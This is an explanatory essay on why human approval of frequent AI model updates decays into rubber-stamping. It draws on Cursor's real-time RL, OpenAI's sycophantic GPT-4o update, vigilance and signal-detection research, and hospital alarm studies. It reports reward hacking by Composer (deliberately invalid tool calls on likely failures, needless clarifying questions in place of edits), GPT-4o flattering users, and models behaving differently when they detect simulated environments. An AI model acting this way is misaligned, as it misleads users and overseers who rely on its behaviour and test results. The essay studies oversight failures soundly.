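# Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping in human review of frequent AI model updates

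## What is a model update, and what would a person be asked to approve?

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that comes with many approval requests, whatever its cause. If it goes far enough, it ends in rubber-stamping, which means approving something without an examination that could have led to rejection. Both are a concern wherever people have to respond to many things that nearly always turn out fine, as in hospital wards, software teams and content moderation. They now matter for AI oversight because at least one company has begun retraining a model on its users' behaviour and releasing a new version several times a day. A person who had to approve each version would mostly see harmless changes.

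Nobody seems to have measured how people behave when they approve a long series of model updates. The evidence comes from other tasks, and how well it applies here depends on what the approver would be looking at. This is less obvious for a model update than for an alarm or a line of code.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A language model consists mostly of weights, a huge collection of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers usually train a model, test it, release it under a name and a number, and then leave the weights unchanged until the next release. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, most providers work this way and give their users a new model every few months. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, from the coding company Cursor, describes a recent example, which Cursor trained jointly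 with SpaceX. The model came out as a numbered release with a model card, a document that reports benchmark results and tests of the model's safeguards. Whoever approves such a release makes one large decision and then has some time before the next.

A continually learning model's weights or stored memory keep changing after release because of what happens while people use it. Training a model on user data before release is not enough. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of Cursor data, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, but it was released as a single numbered version.

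Changes to weights and changes to memory pose different problems for a reviewer. New weights reach everyone who uses that version of the model. Stored memory usually consists of notes about a user or a past task, which the system saves as text and later adds to the model's input without changing the weights. A person can read and delete such a note, and it normally affects one user or one team. But there are far more notes than new sets of weights, since a single conversation can produce several. Memory can also make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that user memory had in some cases increased its model's tendency to flatter, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The distinction between memory and weights may not last. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, a Cursor researcher looked ahead to models that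 encounter a bug or a user's mistake once and permanently keep the experience in their weights.

An update is one change to a deployed model, together with the data and the reward signal that produced it. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, which a company can test, deploy or restore. The update rate is the number of updates that reach users in a given time. An approval gate is a step where a change waits until a person accepts or rejects it.

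### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The clearest public description of a high update rate comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI models built in. (SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), and the editor became Grok Build on November 30, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The old name is the one in nearly all the documents.)

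Cursor started with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer either accepts or does not. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain turned the programmers' responses into rewards, numbers that determine which behaviour training strengthens. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so training favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

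One round of this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor moved quickly because the method uses the model's own recent outputs to estimate which way to move the weights, and that estimate holds only for the version that produced those outputs. Once the weights move, Cursor has to put the new version in front of users to get fresh data.

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent: it reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Cursor's name for its live training is "real-time RL", where RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in a post that the data-science publication Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. One cycle runs as follows:

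1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond to what the model does.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens from these interactions and distil them into rewards. Signs of a good or bad result include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up message.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of those rewards, which yields a new checkpoint.
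4. Cursor runs the checkpoint through its evaluation suites, fixed sets of automated tests, to see whether anything has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and collection starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so up to four or five updates can go out in a day. Step 4 is the only step Jackson and colleagues describe that can stop an update. They don't mention anyone signing off on a checkpoint, and they don't say whether anyone looks at the test results when they are good.

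Adding such a person would disrupt training as well as delay each update. If each checkpoint waited a day for approval, Cursor could either take one training step a day or keep training on data from an outdated version of the model. Cursor says that using outdated data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The pressure on a reviewer to be quick therefore comes from the training method, and more patient managers would not remove it.

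The changes are also small. In a trial that gave some users the retrained Composer 1.5 and others the old version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%. A single five-hour step presumably achieves less. Differences of this size show up in statistics over many thousands of sessions, but a person reading ten sessions would not notice them.

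In a later interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that a new version went out every few hours and that his team was trying to shorten the interval. He expected to lengthen it again as the model takes on longer tasks. In early December 2026, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still listed the old real-time RL post, which described several checkpoints a day, next to the newer Composer 2.5. Cursor seems to have published no later account of how often it updates the model.

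### Two faults that the rewards produced

Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise its reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first concerned tool calls, the commands the model uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out every training example with an invalid tool call, so a task that ended in one could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

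The second problem was subtler. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a reply containing only a clarifying question couldn't be penalized for bad code, and Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function. The post includes a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time.

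In this kind of training the model learns from what deployed checkpoints do, so at least some versions with the habit must have passed the evaluation suites and reached users. It is hard to see how a person approving each update would have done better. The model asked clarifying questions too often, but any single question looks sensible, often more sensible than a hasty edit. If the habit grew over a run of checkpoints, each one would have differed only slightly from the one before, so a reviewer comparing consecutive versions could have approved them all.

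Jackson and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that a model that cheats in simulated training gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. That seems right for broken tool calls, which annoy people. But as they acknowledge, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. It gives no protection against behaviour that users like but that is bad for them. Users also encounter the fault first. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied infrastructure for Composer, said in the interview for Sequoia Capital that a simulated session that goes wrong wastes some computing time, while a live one goes wrong for a customer.

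Cursor has found other odd behavior by monitoring its ordinary training before release. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a model that left long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team occasionally added new rewards in response. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more inventive behavior. When asked to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. The company found these cases with what it calls agentic monitoring tools, which presumably means that AI agents read the logs.

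### What could be on the reviewer's screen

Model weights have no equivalent of the changed lines that a programmer reads when reviewing a colleague's code. Composer 2 builds on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with 1.04 trillion weights according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Reading one weight per second would take about 33,000 years. Only some of the weights change in a given training step, and Dzhulgakov estimated that a file of the differences might be 20 times smaller than the full model, which is roughly one terabyte. That file would still be about 50 gigabytes.

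The number of changed weights is less of a problem for a reviewer than the fact that a single weight has no label or meaning of its own. A model's behaviour comes from billions of multiplications and additions in which each weight plays a tiny part. In Kimi K2.5, 32 billion weights take part in processing each token. A reviewer also can't approve small changes and stop only the large ones, because the size of a numerical change is a poor guide to its effect. For each token, Kimi K2.5 picks eight of 384 sub-networks, called experts, and Dzhulgakov explained that a difference in the fifth decimal place of an intermediate value can make it pick a different expert, though in normal use such differences mostly average out. Interpretability research can identify some of what a network has learned, but it is far from providing a readable account of what changed over a few hours.

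So a reviewer has to go by indirect evidence. There are about five kinds.

- The raw interactions that produced the update. These are complete, and nobody can read them. A billion tokens of English prose would fill something like 7,500 novels, and Cursor collects billions per cycle. Even a large team of reviewers would not change that.
- A sample of the interactions. This is readable, but rare faults slip through: if a bad pattern occurs in one session out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 sessions has less than a 10% chance of containing it. The sample also inherits the blind spots of the pipeline. Anyone who had sampled Composer's training examples during the first fault would have found no broken tool calls at all, because the pipeline had thrown them out.
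- The reward definition, meaning the rules that turn user behaviour into numbers. It is short compared with everything else here, and both of Cursor's faults came from rules about what to count. To spot them in advance, though, a reviewer would have had to work out how training would exploit the rules. And the definition stays the same through most updates, so someone who had to approve it every five hours would be rereading the same text.
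- Test results. These are quick to read and easy to compare, and they cover only what somebody thought to test. CursorBench, the best known of Cursor's suites, consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines of code per task, and scores code quality, efficiency and interactive behaviour as well as correctness. It is a test of whether the model is a good programmer. Scores can also mislead: Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model had an advantage on CursorBench because an old copy of the company's code had got into the training data. Cassano added that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it.
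- Example answers from before and after the update, side by side. This is the form in which a person can best use ordinary judgement. The result depends on who chose the prompts, and a shift in frequency, like the one with the clarifying questions, does not show in a handful of pairs.

Figures from live use are often more informative than any of these, as the editing rate was in Cursor's case. But they come too late for approval before release, because they don't exist until users have the update. A company can partly solve this problem by giving the update to a small group first, though it then has to wait for their reactions.

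### A bad update that passed its review

In April 2025 OpenAI had nearly all of this evidence, at a far lower update rate, and still released a bad update. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI says it put each candidate through automated tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at harm by malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users. Experienced staff also spent considerable time talking to each new model, in sessions OpenAI informally calls vibe checks, to catch problems the other tests miss.

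The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. This shows a gap in Cursor's argument about unforgiving users, because many users liked the new version in the short run.

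The automated tests looked good, but no test in the deployment process measured sycophancy. The trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their worry was partly about tone and style, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

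Approval fatigue does not explain this failure, since the reviewers had few updates to look at and some of them noticed the problem. The failure came afterwards, when OpenAI gave good figures more weight than the reviewers' vague impressions. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on human approval of frequent updates, because a feeling that something is slightly off may be all that an attentive reviewer ever has to report. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such qualitative signals even when the figures look good, and concluded that no launch is small. At Cursor's pace, treating every update as a full launch would mean four or five launches a day. OpenAI also needed about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem, and in three days a model on a five-hour cycle can go through 14 further updates, each trained on what users did with the previous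 one.

### Hit rates, false alarms and the base rate

An example with invented numbers shows how to describe a reviewer's performance and why it is easy to misjudge. Suppose a reviewer decides on 1,000 updates, about seven months' worth at one every five hours, and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all reviewed items that are harmful, is 1%. The reviewer rejects 8 of the 10 harmful updates, so the hit rate, the share of harmful items the reviewer catches, is 80%. The reviewer also rejects 50 of the 990 harmless updates. Each of these is a false alarm, a harmless item that a reviewer flags or rejects. Only 8 of the 58 rejections are therefore correct, and the engineers whose updates were wrongly rejected will have good reason to complain.

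If approval fatigue then sets in, the reviewer looks less closely at the next 1,000 updates. With the same base rate, they reject only 4 of the 10 harmful updates and raise only 20 false alarms. The hit rate has halved, but the share of correct decisions has risen from 94.8% to 97.4%, and there are fewer complaints. A reviewer who rubber-stamps every update would be correct 99% of the time, with a hit rate of zero.

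## Why do reviewers stop looking when almost everything is harmless?

A reviewer can approve every update without being tired or lazy. Psychologists have studied four reasons why people miss rare problems. People miss more the longer they keep watch. They also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, even if they are fresh. They react less to a warning the more often they have seen it, and they check a machine's work less carefully when the machine is usually right. A remedy for one of these can be useless against another, and feedback can improve detection during long watches but worsen it for rare problems.

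### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive throughout, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

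*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's first paper in 1948. Mackworth found a clear decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers how much their work matters may not help either. The decline is probably not a matter of character, since rats and jumping spiders show a similar one and caffeine helps both.

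This vigilance decrement depends on time spent watching without a break, so it may have little to do with approving a checkpoint every five hours. Mackworth's signal was over in a moment, while an update waits until the reviewer decides. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the evidence available in 1971 that detection does not decline at all when the signal stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening also differs from a radar watch in this way, because the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. The vigilance decrement is a bigger worry for someone who watches a model's live behaviour for hours and has to catch a bad action as it happens.

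### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. The searchers could look at each picture for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

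Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could not change their answers, and their miss rate rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. The other half could press a key to take back their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, with no statistically significant effect of rarity. They had evidently noticed many of the tools, but too late to avoid pressing the key for "no tool". Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained the misses of radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the participants in the experiment averaged less than three seconds per picture.

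A later experiment in a hospital makes that doubt hard to maintain. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing that they were in a study and that half the cases were cancers. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the full group had missed 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The comparison isn't clean, because the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. But tiredness is a poor explanation for the difference, since the better results came from a single session of about three hours.

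The effect also seems to apply to each kind of target separately. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal items found 27% of the targets that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. If this carries over to model updates, a reviewer could be quite good at spotting a familiar fault, such as broken tool calls, but poor at spotting one that appears once a year.

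It is less clear why rarity has this effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a T among L shapes 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. When a T was present, people who saw one in only 10% of searches reported more mind wandering than people who saw one in 50%. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets added little to the prediction of who would miss them. Dewis and colleagues rightly don't claim that mind wandering explains everything, because several of their statistical models fitted about equally well and the task was very simple. But if boredom causes many of the misses, more varied work might help even when the base rate stays the same.

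### Repeated warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 22 people looking at pictures of security warnings and ordinary software. Each of the 20 warnings appeared six times, for three seconds each time, mixed in with the other pictures. Over the six showings, activity fell steadily in visual and several other areas, and rose in regions that other researchers have linked to inattention. In a few areas, warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screens, but repetition weakened both responses at about the same rate.

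The people in the scanner did not have to decide whether to obey a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also includes a three-week field study in which people saw permission warnings on mobile devices. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. By the end, nearly 80% of those who saw the changing warnings were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw a fixed design, according to the Fox School of Business, in *Tuning out security warnings*.

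But people don't inevitably learn to ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Firefox users clicked through only a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and Chrome users clicked through a quarter. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the share was a third in Firefox but 70.2% in Chrome, as Bitdefender reported in *Users more aware of browser security warnings, study finds*. This gap suggests that how people respond to a warning depends heavily on its design and on what they have learned it usually means.

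Habituation depends mainly on how many similar-looking items a person sees, but it builds up faster when the items come close together, and attention tends to recover after a break. Earlier experiments that Kirwan and colleagues cite found a drop in attention after two or three exposures. At Cursor's pace, an approver would see that many updates on the first day, probably looking at the same table of test scores each time, though the hours between updates might slow the effect. A new layout might get the approver to look at the table again, but it would not make the table more informative.

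### Machines that are usually right

A reviewer at an approval gate would normally see only checkpoints that had already passed an evaluation suite. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them independently. *Michael is better than Mehmet* cites a definition with two kinds of error, in which people either overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it or follow the machine's bad advice. Automation complacency is a related failure in which people monitor a system too little and miss its mistakes.

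In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected the two ideas by arguing that both come down to a lack of monitoring, in which attention plays the central part, according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*. Both tend to increase when people have a lot to do, and they often decide consciously then to rely on a machine they know is imperfect.

Complacency depends most on the machine's record. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that experts and novices are both susceptible, particularly with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but even then they did worse than people who did the whole task by hand. Some aviation systems fail once in 10 million hours of use, and their operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering,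 and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. In medicine, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case as normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Reviewers get the same signal from a checkpoint that has passed all its tests.

Good tests also make harmful checkpoints rarer among those the reviewer sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 checkpoints are harmful, and the tests stop nine of them while letting all the harmless ones through. The reviewer then sees 991 checkpoints, of which one is harmful, so the base rate has dropped from 1% to about 0.1%. The company should still want better tests, even though they make it harder for the reviewer to stay useful.

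### Sensitivity and the criterion

A reviewer who catches fewer harmful updates than before may have become worse at recognising them or less willing to reject updates. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Suppose each update leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion, and these levels form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless updates and one, centred higher, for harmful updates. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer rejects an update. Raising the criterion reduces both false alarms (harmless updates rejected) and hits (harmful updates rejected), while a larger d′ allows more hits for the same number of false alarms.

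Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch lose sensitivity, meaning they get worse at telling targets from everything else, or just become more reluctant to report anything. Klein and Feltmate describe an influential 1995 analysis of 42 studies that found a loss of sensitivity under a wide variety of conditions. Thomson and colleagues later objected that watchers in many modern experiments raise hardly any false alarms. If these watchers become more reluctant to report, hits fall but false alarms are already too rare to fall much, so the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures and showed some of them words for other creatures as decoys, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the targets and the decoys, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the increase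 in reluctance remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think it goes too far to dismiss the loss of sensitivity altogether.

For rare targets, the evidence points much more clearly to a change in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards not reporting a target, a very large effect, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. Fleck and Mitroff's results fit this pattern. Among the people who could not correct their answers, the average hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 both when half the pictures had a tool and when 2%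 did. However, cautious judgement and a habit of pressing one key would produce the same figures, so the theory cannot distinguish between them.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was present. Mackworth's watchers did better with feedback, but a manager who introduces it to keep reviewers alert may also teach them that they almost never need to reject anything.

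### The best criterion for a rare harm

Someone who wants the best overall result should sometimes let most harmful items through. To see why, take the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given level of suspicion is if the update is harmful than if it is harmless. The reviewer should reject when this ratio exceeds a threshold, β. If *p* is the base rate, the best threshold is

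β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(benefit of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)]

where a correct pass means approving a harmless update. The formula follows from comparing the two choices. Before anyone looks, the odds that an update is harmful are *p*/(1 − *p*). The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. Rejecting is the better choice when the resulting odds exceed the second bracket, the payoff ratio, and rearranging that condition gives β.

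With two bell curves, the hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. A fairly capable reviewer might have d′ = 2 and a payoff ratio of 1, meaning that both kinds of mistake matter equally. If half of all updates are harmful, β is 1 and the hit rate is Φ(1), or about 84%. If 1% are harmful, β is 99, ln β is about 4.6, and the hit rate falls to Φ(1 − 2.3), or about 10%, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and alert as before.

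| Share of updates that are harmful | Weight of a miss compared with a false alarm | β | Hit rate | Share of harmless updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | equal | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | equal | 999 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and wrong approvals and wrong rejections count equally. A reviewer who reads every update and uses the best threshold makes about 9.5 wrong decisions on average, while one who approves everything without reading makes 10. If each review takes half an hour, the careful reviewer spends 500 hours to avoid half a mistake on average. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the time is better spent on something else.

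Making a miss count 100 times as much as a false alarm brings the hit rate back to 84%. Reading the updates is then clearly worthwhile. If each wrongly rejected update counts as a loss of one unit, approving all 1,000 updates loses 1,000 units, and reading them reduces the expected loss to about 316. But the reviewer rejects about 158 harmless updates. At Cursor's pace, that would mean stopping the training cycle without good reason about five times a week, which the engineers would presumably not tolerate for long.

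Better evidence can raise the hit rate without making reviewers reject many harmless updates. With d′ = 4 and equal weight on both kinds of error, a reviewer facing a 1% base rate would catch about 80% of the harmful updates and reject fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Pressuring reviewers will not produce these results if the screen does not show what changed.

Reviewers also act on how much false alarms and misses matter to them, which may differ from how much they matter to the company or the public. Colleagues notice a wrongly rejected update within hours and know who rejected it. A wrongly approved one harms users, who may never find out why, and the reviewer can point out that it also passed the tests. If 1% of updates are harmful and a false alarm is five times as bad for the reviewer as a miss, the reviewer does best by catching only about 2% of the harmful updates. This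 amounts to rubber-stamping, and it can happen without anyone being careless.

People don't follow the formula exactly. Judging from the average rates that Evans and colleagues report, the radiologists' threshold rose from a β of roughly 0.6 in the laboratory to 1.2 in the clinic. With the same payoffs in both settings, the formula would have raised it 99-fold. For 1.2 to be the best threshold when 1% of the cases are cancers, a missed cancer would have to count about 80 times as much as needlessly calling a healthy woman back for further tests. That seems a reasonable attitude for a radiologist, and it may be why radiologists still caught 70% of the cancers in the clinic. These figures are rough, because they come from 50 cancers and pool several readers. Sensitivity (d′) also differed, at about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the criterion may not account for the whole difference.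 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weakened the prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that intrinsic motivation did too. So reviewers won't inevitably approve everything when base rates are low, but somebody has to give them a reason to care about misses.

### Is "fatigue" the right word?

Falling scrutiny looks much the same from the outside whatever causes it, so "approval fatigue" is a convenient name for it but can be badly wrong as a diagnosis. The reviewer with the 10% hit rate would miss nine in ten harmful updates even on the first morning, when well rested.

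Even a gradual decline in detection does not prove that anyone is tired. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which found that people on watch tend to expect too many targets at first, and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. The analysis found strong support for the view that this adjustment is a major cause of the decline. Similarly, an approver who rejects several updates in the first week and none in the third month may have learned how few updates are harmful. The cause is also unclear when people click through an AI agent's permission requests, and when clinicians ignore alerts, which they may do because they are overloaded or because they have become desensitized.

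Managers can tell some of these causes apart by what changes the hit rate. If it falls between Monday morning and Friday afternoon, shorter shifts should help. If it recovers when the approval screen gets a new layout, habituation was probably part of the problem. If it stays low all week and a new layout makes no difference, the reviewer may be responding sensibly to rare harms and to a job in which rejecting an update causes more trouble than approving one, in which case time off would not help.

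## What do hospital alarms and medication alerts show?

Hospital staff have responded for decades to warnings that nearly always turn out to be harmless. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor with an alert about an allergy or a risky combination of drugs. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reports that wrong or late responses to alarms led to 98 recorded incidents in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. The review covers seven surveys and interview studies of intensive care nurses, so it mostly records what nurses think about alarms, and video studies have found out more about what they do.

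### Nurses on camera

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or should have. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

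| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: response time estimated by a statistical model | Ward: response time estimated by the model | Ward: time by which nurses had responded to half the alarms | Ward: time by which they had responded to three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
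| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The estimated response time roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. The last two columns suggest that nurses slowed down for some alarms rather than all of them. Even when a ward patient's monitor had sounded 80 or more useless alarms, nurses responded to half of the potentially critical ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than in the quietest group, but a quarter went unanswered for almost an hour. The nurses seem to have decided that some alarms could wait, though the busiest group on the ward contained only 58 alarms, probably from a handful of patients. The study was also too small to adjust for how sick the patients were or how much else the nurses had to do.

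Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues (2017) then filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. In 551 hours, the monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. This time, the number of recent non-actionable alarms did not predict how fast nurses responded, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Bonafide and colleagues suggested that exposure over months or years may matter more than exposure in the last two hours. Nurses responded more slowly towards the end of the workday.

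HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond to an alarm, but averaged about a minute for the 50 important ones. That is impressive, since only 0.4% of alarms were important and Wolfe's laboratory searchers often missed rare targets. The nurses must have been able to tell which alarms were serious before they reached the room.

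*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) gives some idea of how nurses decide which alarms to answer. In a Dutch neonatal unit with private rooms, the researchers recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten infants. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms. Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and much less likely to come for a ventilator alarm. They responded faster to infants who were unstable. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted.

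Waiting a few seconds to see whether an alarm stopped was often sensible, since half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds. (In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.) In a questionnaire, the Dutch nurses did not report receiving more alarms than they could handle. However, Joshi and colleagues counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse came, so their study can't show how many of the ignored alarms warranted a visit.

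### What an override rate means

Prescribers override a medication alert when they dismiss it and go ahead with the order. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts.

This figure alone doesn't show whether anyone was paying attention. If only 1% of alerts matter, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 99%. Many of the Alabama alerts were unhelpful. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, while the rest concerned a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. A patient who has taken a drug safely since the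 allergy was recorded can probably take it again. Many of the recorded reactions were also minor or, like nausea, not allergies.

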